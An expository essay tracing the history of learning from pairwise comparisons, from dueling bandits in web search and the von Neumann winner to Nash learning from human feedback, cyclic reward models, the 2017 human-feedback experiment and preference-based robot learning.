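| Does a reward model generalise to unseen items? | There is none, so a new option starts without a record | Yes, it can score answers that nobody has compared |

If bad answers only take up a lab's contractors' time, comparing two terrible answers is about as expensive as comparing two good ones. The right measure is then the number of comparisons the lab needs, not regret. Yue and Joachims also studied this version of the problem in 2011. They proved that Beat the Mean can find, with a chosen probability, an option within a chosen distance ε of the best after a number of duels roughly proportional to K / ε².

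Even that result is of little direct use for a language model, because K would be the number of possible answers. A reward model avoids the problem by scoring the text itself. DBGD's regret bound doesn't depend on the number of options either, but it grows with the square root of the number of weights. The ranker in the 2009 experiment had 367 weights, while even a small InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion.

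## Preference cycles and a solution reached twice

Most algorithms for dueling bandits look for a Condorcet winner, but there may be no option that beats all the others, even when every judge is consistent. Suppose 100 people rank three answers to the same question:

| People | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 35 | B, C, A |
| 35 | C, A, B |

Sixty-five of them prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 70 prefer C to A. Each answer loses to another, so the group's preferences form a cycle even though no individual's preferences do.

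No set of scores can describe this group, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this problem affects every model that derives the probability of a choice from two scores. The Bradley–Terry model is the most common of these. When fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons, it gives A, B and C scores of about −0.07, 0 and 0.07. It predicts that C beats B 52% of the time, but the true figure is 35%. A language model trained to maximise these scores would learn to give answer C every time, even though 65% of people prefer B to C.

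The scores also depend on which pairs the labellers see. If they compared B with C far more often than the other pairs, B would get the highest score.

### A mixture that no answer beats

We can treat the choice of an answer as a game. Two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's pick, and the 100 people vote between the two. A player's payoff is their answer's share of the votes minus one half. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who always picks C loses to an opponent who picks B, so a good player has to vary their picks, as in rock-paper-scissors.

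Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a player picks each answer. A beats B by 0.15, B beats C by 0.15, and C beats A by 0.20. To be unbeatable, the player must break even against each answer:

$$\text{against } A: \quad 0.20\,c - 0.15\,b = 0$$

$$\text{against } B: \quad 0.15\,a - 0.15\,c = 0$$

$$\text{against } C: \quad 0.15\,b - 0.20\,a = 0$$

So a equals c, and b is a third larger than either. Since the three must add up to one, the player should pick A 30% of the time, B 40% and C 30%. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the largest share because C beats A by the widest margin and B beats C.

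In general, a mixture that picks option a with probability w(a) is unbeatable if

$$\sum_a w(a)\,\varepsilon(a,b) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every option } b$$

where ε(a, b) is again a's advantage over b. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, named such a mixture the von Neumann winner. Its existence follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. The theorem states that a zero-sum game has a value, an amount that one player can guarantee to win on average and the other can guarantee not to exceed in losses. When both players have the same options and payoffs, neither can have an edge, so the value is zero, and each player has a mixture that at least ties with anything the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that option alone.

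The tie holds only on average. Whichever answer the mixture produces, at least 65 of the 100 people would have preferred one specific alternative.

Voting theorists had described this mixture decades earlier. They call it a maximal lottery, because it selects a candidate by a lottery that no other lottery beats. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) traces it to papers by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, among others, and equates it with the von Neumann winner. Dudík and colleagues had presented it as a new concept. They cite the voting theorist Markus Schulze but neither Kreweras nor Fishburn, so they seem to have rediscovered it independently.

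Dudík and colleagues took from Schulze a test called independence of clones, which requires that adding an exact copy of an option not change the outcome. Some other ways of settling a cycle fail this test, including choosing the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. In the cycle above, each answer beats one other. If a copy of A is added, C beats two answers while the rest still beat one, so C becomes the only Copeland winner. The von Neumann winner only divides A's 30% between the two copies. They consider passing this test essential because a large collection of ranking rules may contain many that behave identically.

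### Two learners play each other

A learner still has to find the mixture without knowing the win probabilities. The method that Dudík and colleagues used came from Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, who were not concerned with cycles at all. They wanted to reuse the many existing algorithms for ordinary bandits, which need a numerical payout. Their method, called Sparring, creates a payout by letting two learners compete:

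1. A left learner and a right learner each pick an option.
2. A user compares the two options.
3. The learner whose option wins receives a payout of 1, and the other receives 0.
4. Each learner updates its records as though it had pulled the arm of an ordinary bandit.

Ailon and colleagues tested Sparring in 16 simulated scenarios with six options each, running it 400 times in each scenario for up to 32,000 rounds. It had lower regret than Interleaved Filter, Beat the Mean and two other new methods in every scenario. None of the scenarios contained a cycle. In 15 of them, each option had a hidden value that determined its chances of winning, and the last used the win probabilities that Yue and Joachims had estimated on arXiv's search engine.

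Ailon and colleagues could not prove that Sparring works with the usual bandit algorithms. The standard proofs assume that each arm has a fixed average payout, but here an arm's payout depends on the other learner's choices, which change as it learns. They worried that the two learners might get each other stuck on poor options. They noted that algorithms designed for payouts set by an adversary avoid this difficulty.

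Dudík and colleagues took this route in 2015, using an algorithm of that kind called Exp4.P. They also let the best option depend on context, such as the query and what the engine knows about the user. The learner then chooses among policies, which are rules for picking an option in each context. With K options, T rounds and N policies, they proved that the regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most on the order of

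$$\sqrt{K\,T \ln(N/\delta)}$$

Squaring the number of policies therefore raises the bound by only about 40%.

Low regret leads to the von Neumann winner because each learner does nearly as well as any single policy would have done against the same opponents. Suppose the right learner has played A too often. The left learner could then have won more by always playing C, but if its regret is low, such an opportunity cannot persist. Over many rounds, each learner's average play approaches a mixture that nothing beats, though its current play may keep moving from A to C to B and back to A.

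The algorithm must store a weight for every policy, which is impractical when there are billions. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes how Dudík and colleagues avoided this by solving a smaller, equivalent game. They use an ordinary classification program to find the best policy for a given set of losses, and the number of exploratory duels they need depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. However, regret then grows with T to the power of two thirds instead of one half.

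### Christiano's post

Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 experiment at OpenAI and DeepMind, reached the same solution while working on a different problem, how a person should supervise an AI system. In his blog post *Optimizing with comparisons*, he finds it hard to rate a single action between 0 and 1, because a fair rating depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. Comparing two actions seems much easier to him.

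He considers making ratings work by spreading them across the whole scale. The rater would have to give noticeably different scores to slightly different actions, or the system would have no incentive to make small improvements. The rater would also have to be extremely consistent from one judgment to the next. These demands conflict, and any noise in the ratings makes the problem worse.

Christiano proposes replacing ratings with a function C(a, a′) that is positive when action a is better than a′ and negative when it is worse. To train the system, one draws two actions from it, compares them and adjusts the system to make the first do better, treating the second as fixed. If the comparisons come from a hidden value V, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), this amounts to maximising V. Christiano observes that if the comparisons form cycles, C gives the payoffs of a zero-sum game, and training,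 if it converges, leads to the game's minimax equilibrium. For a finite set of actions, that equilibrium is the von Neumann winner.

Christiano calls the equilibrium "the only possibly-sensible solution", though he adds that it might still not be sensible. He defends it because it uses only actions that no alternative reliably outperforms. In the example with 100 people, C beats A head to head, but A wins 65% of the votes against B, while C would win 35%. So there is a case for keeping A in the mixture.

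He also says that one system can play both sides of the game, so Sparring's two learners are unnecessary. He thinks the most important application is to train a function to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and then train the system on those predictions. The 2017 experiment adopted this plan with one large change. Its predictor scored each piece of behaviour separately, so it could not represent a cycle.

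The archived copies of the post carry no date. A user named Olivia Schaefer created Arbital's page for a related post, *Reward engineering*, on 24 January 2016, which suggests, but does not establish, a similar date for this one. Christiano presents learning from predicted preferences as something to try, so he probably wrote before the 2017 experiment. If he wrote in late 2015 or 2016, both Sparring and the von Neumann winner were already in print. The post mentions no work on bandits or voting. The only technical paper it mentions is Abbeel and Ng's from 2004, in a passage on imitation, and its references to other material concern imitation, human feedback and Christiano's own earlier proposals.

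Christiano appears to have rediscovered the solution independently. He started from the problem of supervising AI, and the only terminology he shares with the bandit papers is standard game theory. He also didn't need those papers to reach the same result, since anyone who writes preferences as a zero-sum game can get the solution from von Neumann's minimax theorem. He doesn't mention the earlier work, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't know it, because blog posts often omit their sources.

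### Nash learning at DeepMind

By 2023 researchers were applying the game to language models. Kaufmann and colleagues credit Wang, Liu and Jin with first considering learning from human feedback in this form, in a paper that year. The best-known version came from DeepMind that December. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two answers together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. Because it doesn't score answers individually, it can represent cycles. Unlike the reward model, it also doesn't depend on which pairs people happened to compare, at least with unlimited data.

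The target is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy is again the mixture that no rival beats. Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in ordinary RLHF, and prove that this makes the equilibrium unique.

They argue that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than the answer with the highest reward does. If five people in the example switch from the ranking B, C, A to A, B, C, the answer the Bradley–Terry model scores highest changes from C to A, and a language model trained on those scores would change its answer completely. The unbeatable mixture of A, B and C only moves from 30%, 40% and 30% to 30%, 30% and 40%.

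In training, the language model writes one answer and an opponent writes another. The preference model's estimate that the first answer wins serves as the reward. In their main algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model π and the starting model μ:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{1-\beta}\, \mu(y \mid x)^{\beta}$$

At β = 0 the model plays against itself, and at β = 1 it always plays against its starting version. The blend helps with the cycling that can occur when two learners adapt to each other. Most methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past versions approaches the equilibrium, and storing every version of a large language model takes a lot of space. Munos and colleagues prove that with Nash-MD the latest version approaches the equilibrium, at a distance of at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) after T steps, where τ is the strength of the penalty.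 The proof applies when the algorithm can set the probability of each answer separately, which a neural network cannot do.

They tested the method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The table shows how often each version beat an ordinary RLHF model.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
| Itself (β = 0) | 48.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.25 | 51.9% |
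| Blend, β = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Starting model (β = 1) | 14.8% |

Using a little of the starting model seems to help, but using a lot clearly hurts. The results fluctuate at low values of β, so the exact best value is uncertain. Munos and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that their approach beats RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned judges and the team did not tune either carefully.

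The version with β = 0.125 also beat all 12 other models in the comparison, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Three lower-ranked models form a cycle. The self-play version beat the version with β = 0.5, which beat the RLHF model, which beat the self-play version. But two of those three wins were by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the cycle may well be noise.

Munos and colleagues mention dueling bandits once, as the "well-studied" problem that some work on reinforcement learning generalises. They do not cite Yue, Ailon or Dudík, and they credit the minimax theorem directly to von Neumann. Rémi Munos knew the field, having co-written two papers on dueling bandits in 2014, one of which introduced RUCB. The missing citations are therefore not evidence that the idea reached DeepMind by another route. But his earlier papers are not proof that he took it from dueling bandits, particularly as RUCB assumes that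 a Condorcet winner exists.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same people, restates the case for the equilibrium in practical terms: a model trained to do at least as well as any opponent may be more robust than one trained to beat whichever system produced the data.

### One player instead of two

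Swamy and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Google, explicitly connected RLHF to the bandit work. They cite Yue and Joachims for the use of comparisons in search, a 2012 paper by Yue and others for the idea of two policies competing, and Dudík and colleagues for the von Neumann winner. Their table of RLHF algorithms lists Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, the 2009 method for tuning search engines, beside PPO and direct preference optimisation. Alekh Agarwal, one of the team, had also commented on the 2015 paper before it appeared.

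They object that the earlier methods use two competing networks, which are unstable to train and take up twice the memory, and they prove that one is enough. If two identical learners start from the same strategy, each receives the same feedback and makes the same update, because the game is the same from both sides. They therefore remain identical after every round, and the second is redundant. If the remaining learner has regret Reg(T) after T rounds of playing itself, its average strategy can lose to any rival by at most 2 Reg(T) / T, where the payoff runs from −1 for certain defeat to 1 for certain victory.

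In practice, their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization, draws several outputs from the model, compares them in pairs and sets each output's reward to the share of the others it beats. Christiano had sketched something close to this, but without the proof they provide.

Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, not language models, and a program supplied the preferences. When the preferences came from a single reward, it needed less data than a method that learned a reward model. When they combined groups whose preferences formed a cycle, their method found the mixture, while the reward-model method always settled on a single behaviour.

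They also offer an example without a cycle. Half the population prefers one option and half the other. A small error in the reward model makes the system choose the same option every time, which leaves half the people dissatisfied. The game does not solve this problem. If 51 people in 100 prefer the first option, it is the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium is to choose it every time. At exactly 50 each, every mixture is an equilibrium, including the two that always choose the same option. Unless the penalty for drifting keeps some variety, the equilibrium protects a minority only when there is a cycle.

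### Reward models that allow cycles

A preference model has to read every pair of answers, which makes it slow. Comparing 100 answers with one another takes 4,950 readings, whereas a reward model needs only 100. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a way to represent cycles at the lower cost. Their network gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per answer, (u, v), the score of answer i against answer j is

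$$s(i,j) = u_i v_j - v_i u_j$$

and the logistic function turns this into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If v is the same for every answer, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, and the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

If each pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow of length one from the same point, the score is the sine of the angle from the first arrow to the second. Three arrows 120 degrees apart each score 0.87 against the next, so each answer beats the next 70% of the time, and the third beats the first, which completes a cycle. With enough numbers per answer, the method can represent any set of pairwise preferences.

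Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI judgments of chatbot answers. Their model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. A single ranking can get at most two thirds of a three-way cycle right. The test used new pairs from the data the models had trained on, so it mostly shows that their model can represent a cycle, which the formula already guarantees.

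On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% when the underlying language model had 2 billion parameters, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% when it had 8 billion. Each RewardBench question has one answer marked as correct, so the improvement may come from a more flexible score rather than from handling cycles.

The evidence that allowing cycles makes a better chatbot is weak. Zhang and colleagues used each kind of model to train a chatbot. In one comparison, the chatbot trained with their model beat GPT-4 Turbo 48.3% of the time, against 44.2% for the one trained with Bradley–Terry scores. But its answers were also about a fifth longer, and the AI judges in such tests tend to favour length. After the test's own correction for length, its win rate was 37.7%, against 42.2% for the Bradley–Terry chatbot. The same reversal occurred in the last round of all four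 comparisons they ran.

Their references include Dudík and colleagues, and REBEL, a 2024 method for training language models on differences in reward. Gokul Swamy and Thorsten Joachims co-wrote the REBEL paper with others, so by then the two lines of research shared authors as well as citations.

In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) cite Dudík, Munos and Swamy together when noting that a Condorcet winner may not exist. They analyse how fast a system can learn while it collects comparisons, using a simplified version of Zhang and colleagues' model. Their regret measures how far one of the two players falls short of the equilibrium. Unlike the strong regret of dueling bandits, it ignores the other player, which is used only for training.

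Lee and colleagues prove that a penalty for drifting makes this learning faster. With the penalty, the shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the error in the estimated preferences, so halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter, rather than to a half as it would without the penalty. Earlier proofs relied on the particular penalty that RLHF normally uses. The new proof covers a broad family of penalties and shows that a simple algorithm's total regret grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the available answers are varied enough to reveal every relevant feature of people's preferences.

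### Whether one score is enough

Swamy and colleagues note that if people's preferences do follow a single reward, the equilibrium is to choose whatever earns the highest reward. Learning the whole game then has no advantage in principle, and a reward model takes less compute to run. The case for the more general methods therefore depends on how often preferences form cycles.

Individuals seldom produce preference cycles when the task is simple, as Microsoft's assessors showed when they compared web pages. Psychologists have studied whether individuals' preferences form cycles since at least Amos Tversky's work in 1969. Munos and colleagues treat the question as unsettled and base their argument mainly on the preferences of groups.

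The evidence from search is mixed. Nearly all the sets of rankers that Zoghi and colleagues simulated had a Condorcet winner. But Dudík and colleagues, using 136 rankers from a Microsoft dataset, found that the chance of a Condorcet winner fell rapidly as the number of rankers grew. They simulated people looking for general information on a broad topic, which they considered more realistic than the ideal user in some earlier experiments, who examines every result. The cycles were small, however. In more than a million sets of rankers, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five rankers and usually consisted of one or three.

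A language model can give far more answers than a search company has rankers, which makes it less likely that one answer beats all the others. But the papers on language models offer little direct evidence of cycles. Munos and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical population, and Zhang and colleagues constructed their own. Swamy and colleagues point to the high rate of disagreement among people who judge chatbot answers, but people can disagree about every pair of answers without their combined preferences forming a cycle.

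The usual preference data would hardly reveal a cycle. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's contractors ranked whole sets of answers, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the contractor's choices would have formed one had she seen the answers in pairs. A cycle in the group's preferences would show up only if many people judged the same three answers, but in most preference datasets each answer appears in a single comparison.

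## The 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind experiment and its sources

In 2017 Paul Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI worked with three researchers at DeepMind to try out Christiano's plan of training a system on predicted preferences. They trained agents, programs that observe their surroundings and act on them, to play Atari games or control simulated robots.

### The agent, the clips and the predictor

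Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward function, a formula that gives the agent a number after each action. Nobody knows how to write one for a robot scrambling an egg, and a rough attempt may reward the wrong behaviour. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but that is difficult when the robot's body is nothing like a human one. People also cannot rate all of the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience that the agent learns from. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use and that required them only to recognise good behaviour.

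Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them, in which case the program discards the pair.
3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns from the judgments collected so far how much reward to give each moment of behaviour.

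The three processes run at the same time, so the agent keeps practising between judgments. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an agent that was still moving at random. After that, people were asked for comparisons less often as training went on.

Christiano and colleagues also removed clues that would have let the system learn the goal without people. For example, they blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also removed the restarts that many simulated tasks trigger when the robot falls over, because the agent could have learned from the restarts that falling is bad.

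When the researchers collected all the judgments at the start of training, the results were poor. The predictor had seen only early, clumsy behaviour and had learned only part of the goal. In the tennis-like game Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Collecting new judgments during training lets people correct such behaviour as it appears.

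The length of the clips also mattered. On the robot tasks, the system would have needed many more comparisons to do as well with single frames as it did with clips. Longer clips gave more information per judgment but less per frame. People needed some time to understand the situation in even a very short clip, so the team chose the shortest length at which people spent most of their time watching rather than working out what was going on.

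### Asking where the predictors disagree

Some comparisons improve the predictor more than others. To find the more useful ones, Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors on different random samples of the judgments. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each predictor estimate which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the estimates varied most.

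Suppose the three predictors estimate the left clip's chance of winning at 90%, 50% and 10%. A judgment on this pair will show that at least one estimate is badly wrong. If all three estimates are 50%, the outcome is just as uncertain, but the method skips the pair because the predictors agree.

The team compared choosing pairs by disagreement with choosing them at random, using a program that judged each pair by the true reward. The results were mixed, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement made the agent worse. Christiano and colleagues call this way of choosing pairs a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the agent, an idea for which they cite a 2012 paper by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag.

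### Seven hundred comparisons for a robot

| Task | Comparisons by people | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly contractors | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors | Clear learning on most games, better than the true reward on one |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | The researchers | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
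| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | The researchers | Learned in under an hour of judging |
| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | 1,300 | The researchers | Stayed level for much of the time |

Each judgment took three to five seconds on average, so the experiments with people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a typical Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the American minimum wage, and $25 in computing. Reducing the number of comparisons much further would therefore have saved little.

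On the robot tasks, people's judgments were between half as useful and just as useful as the same number of judgments by the program that knew the true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's judgments did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the predictor had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to success, which gives an agent more guidance than a reward for success alone. Something similar happened in the racing game Enduro. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car and so rarely earns a reward, but the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

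In the puzzle game Qbert, by contrast, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are hard to follow. Each result with human judges also comes from a single run, so part of the difference between people and the program may be luck.

The contractors were applying written rules more than expressing their own tastes. For the one-legged robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further to the right, and to use height as a tiebreaker. On a four-legged robot called Ant, people's judgments worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions gave priority to standing upright. The robot and Atari benchmarks therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that somebody has already put into words. The backflip is better evidence that comparisons can convey a goal for which nobody has a formula,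 though the researchers judged those clips, not the contractors.

### The 2017 reference list

Christiano and colleagues credit the formula that turns rewards into choices to Bradley and Terry, the psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard, and Arpad Elo, who devised the chess ratings. Their reference list includes no work on dueling bandits or learning to rank from clicks, and nothing by Joachims or Yue.

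The list includes ten works on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for preferences follows Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli. If the search work influenced the 2017 experiment through its acknowledged sources, it probably did so through these papers.

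### A ranking program inside a robot

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked on swarms of small robots at Université Paris-Sud. Engineers may know what a swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, so they can neither write a reward for the robot nor demonstrate its task. They can still say which of two attempts looks better. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) built a learning method on such judgments. They described it as partly inspired by learning to rank, citing a 2005 paper by Joachims on support vector machines, and ran their experiments with his ranking software, SVMrank.

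A search engine's ranker scores pages, but this one has to score a policy, the rule by which a robot chooses its actions. The robot first records its sensor readings and motor commands at every step and groups similar records into clusters. One cluster might contain the moments when it is close to a wall, for example. A policy is then described by the share of time μ_i that the robot spends in each cluster i, and its estimated value is a weighted sum:

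$$J = \sum_i w_i \mu_i$$

The Ranking SVM searches for weights that make the preferred policy score at least one point higher than the other in every pair the expert has compared. Joachims had applied the same condition to web pages.

Suppose there are two clusters, open floor and wall. One policy spends 70% of its time on open floor and 30% at the wall, another spends 20% and 80%, and the expert prefers the first. The smallest weights that put the first policy a full point ahead are 1 for open floor and −1 for the wall, which give scores of 0.4 and −0.6. The robot can now try a third policy and score it without the expert watching. If that policy spends 90% of its time on open floor and 10% at the wall, its score is 0.8.

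In each round, the robot tries out random variations of its best policy and shows the expert only the one with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for behaviour unlike anything the expert has seen. The bonus is necessary because a situation the robot has never encountered has a weight of zero, so the ranker alone would not lead it to explore.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a robot crossing a maze, with preferences that followed a fixed rule favouring policies that got closer to the exit or reached it sooner. The robot reached the exit after showing the expert 39 policies on average. A similar search that used the expert's preferences directly, with no ranker to filter out poor candidates, needed 140. The ranker learned very little when it received the 121 internal weights of the robot's controller instead of a description of the robot's behaviour, because a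 small change in those weights can change the behaviour completely.

This estimate of value has much the same form as the one in the 2017 experiment. If each moment of a demonstration belongs to one cluster, the weighted sum equals the average weight of the robot's cluster across all moments. Christiano's predictor also gives each moment a number and adds the numbers up, but it computes them with a neural network.

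In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) kept the Ranking SVM and improved how the program chooses which behaviours to show the expert. For each candidate, the program trains the ranker twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate to the best behaviour so far and once as if she had not. It then estimates how good the better of the two behaviours would be, giving more weight to the answer that fits the earlier judgments more easily. This criterion comes from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommending products, and Christiano and colleagues mention it as better in principle than their own.

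On two simulated problems, choosing doses for a cancer patient and driving an underpowered car up a hill, the method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds on one problem and seven on the other, but it started from an expert's solution. A program again supplied the preferences.

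### Short clips without a ranker

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, at Oregon State University, objected that Akrour's expert had to judge long demonstrations. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), they asked for comparisons of short clips instead, usually of 10 or 20 steps, with both clips in a pair starting from the same situation. Christiano's team adopted the short clips but dropped the common starting point, because they did not assume that a game could be reset to any chosen moment.

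Wilson and colleagues did not use a Ranking SVM. They assumed that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and tends to prefer the clip that is closer to it. If d_i and d_j are the expected distances between two clips and what the ideal policy would have done, then

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{d_j - d_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how often the expert errs. The curve is Thurstone's, though they took it from a 2005 paper by Chu and Ghahramani on learning preferences. After each answer, the program updates its beliefs about which policies could be the ideal one.

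They also used disagreement to choose their questions. The program draws two policies that fit the answers so far, runs both from the same situation, and asks the expert to compare them if they behave differently enough. A slower method estimates how much the program would learn from each answer. On the hill-climbing car task, 50 questions chosen by the slower method worked as well as more than 500 random ones. On two of the four tasks, neither method was much better than random choice, similar to the mixed result of 2017.

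All of this work used a simulated expert who answered according to the model's own assumptions. Christiano and colleagues pointed this out and doubted whether the method would work with real people or on complex tasks.

### Coactive learning at Cornell

Joachims was moving from search towards robots at the same time. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed that a system could learn by making a suggestion and having the user return something a little better, though not necessarily the best possible. A searcher who skips the first link and clicks on the second has in effect returned a list with the second link on top. Someone who corrects a machine translation has returned a better text.

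In a dueling bandit the learner picks both options, but here the user supplies one of them. The learning rule, called the Preference Perceptron, is very simple. Let φ(x, y) be the features of suggestion y in situation x, and let ȳ be the user's improvement. The system shows the y with the highest score w · φ(x, y) and then changes its weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(x, \bar y) - \phi(x, y)$$

For example, a robot might carry a vase past a wall, coming within 0.1 metres of it and tilting the vase by 0.5 radians. The user corrects the path to 0.4 metres and 0.3 radians. Starting from zero, the weights become 0.3 for distance and −0.2 for tilt, so the corrected path scores 0.06 and the original −0.07. RankNet's loss would change a linear scorer's weights in the same direction, but by less as the preferred path's score rises further above the other's.

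Shivaswamy and Joachims measured regret as the average difference in value between the best suggestion and the one the system made. If each correction closes at least a fraction α of that gap, the regret after T rounds is at most

$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha \sqrt{T}}$$

where w_* contains the user's true weights, which the system never sees, and R limits the size of the features. Four times as many rounds halve the bound. Corrections that fall short of α add a further term.

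In the proof, each update increases w · w_* by exactly the value gained from the correction. The system always shows the option that scores highest under w, so an update never points in the same direction as w, and the length of w grows no faster than 2R√T. The total gain from all the corrections is therefore at most 2R‖w_*‖√T, so the system cannot keep making suggestions that leave room for large gains.

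To check whether clicks yield improvements, they returned to the 16 students who had searched with normal, swapped and reversed Google results. For each question, they moved every result the student had clicked to the top of the first list. Human judges rated the new list better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the rest, the list had not changed because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing.

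They then compared the Preference Perceptron with a Ranking SVM on Yahoo's graded search data, with simulated users. The perceptron had lower regret for most of the test. It also took about 30 minutes, while the Ranking SVM, which had to be retrained repeatedly, took about 20 hours.

### A search page for robot movements

Shivaswamy and Joachims had guessed that their model would suit personal robots. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik, Joachims and colleagues, 2013) applied it to Baxter, a robot that moved groceries across a checkout counter. The robot had to learn, for example, to keep a knife away from people and to hold eggs upright and close to the counter.

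The robot generates possible movements, called trajectories, scores them and shows them in ranked order in a simulator. The user goes down the list and clicks on the first trajectory that is better than the top one. She can also take hold of the robot's arm and move one point of its path. Jain and colleagues compare ranking trajectories to web search, where people can't easily name the best pages for a query but can rank the results they see by clicking on them.

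The Preference Perceptron's rule updates the weights. The features describe the position of the arm, the motion of the object and its distance from fragile, sharp or hot things. For evaluation only, an expert graded 1,300 trajectories from 1 to 5. Over the first 20 rounds of feedback on a new task, the robot's top three choices had an average NDCG of 0.83. A planner with hand-written preferences scored 0.57, and a learner that treated every correction as the ideal movement scored 0.46.

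Five people who had not worked on the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks. Each task took them about three clicks, two corrections of the arm and just over five minutes. Their average ratings of the movements they had taught ranged from 3.0 to 4.4 out of 5. The study was small, but it had real users, unlike the experiments by Wilson's group and the early ones by Akrour's. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added a second robot, PR2, and a third way of giving feedback.

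The Cornell team cited the paper by Wilson and colleagues that Christiano would later follow. They described it as recent work on learning rewards from feedback, and claimed to improve on it by allowing for poor corrections and taking account of the objects around the robot. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (2014) cited both Cornell papers, as did Akrour's group in the same year.

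### The lines meet in 2014

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, present search and robotics as two branches of one field, in which a computer makes proposals and a person responds. They describe Yue and Joachims's 2009 algorithm, which compares a ranker with a slightly altered copy, and name both interleaving and the dueling bandit framework. They see the main difference between Jain's robot and their own system as the division of labour. The Cornell user explores, by finding or making a better movement, while their own user only judges. In a poster on the project, Akrour and colleagues list "Information retrieval" among its forerunners, with Joachims's name beside it.

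Their new method keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after each judgment, instead of using the Ranking SVM. It assumes that the user never errs when two behaviours differ in value by more than some unknown amount, and that below this amount the user errs more often the closer the values are. The paper mentions Luce and Shepard's choice rule as a common alternative.

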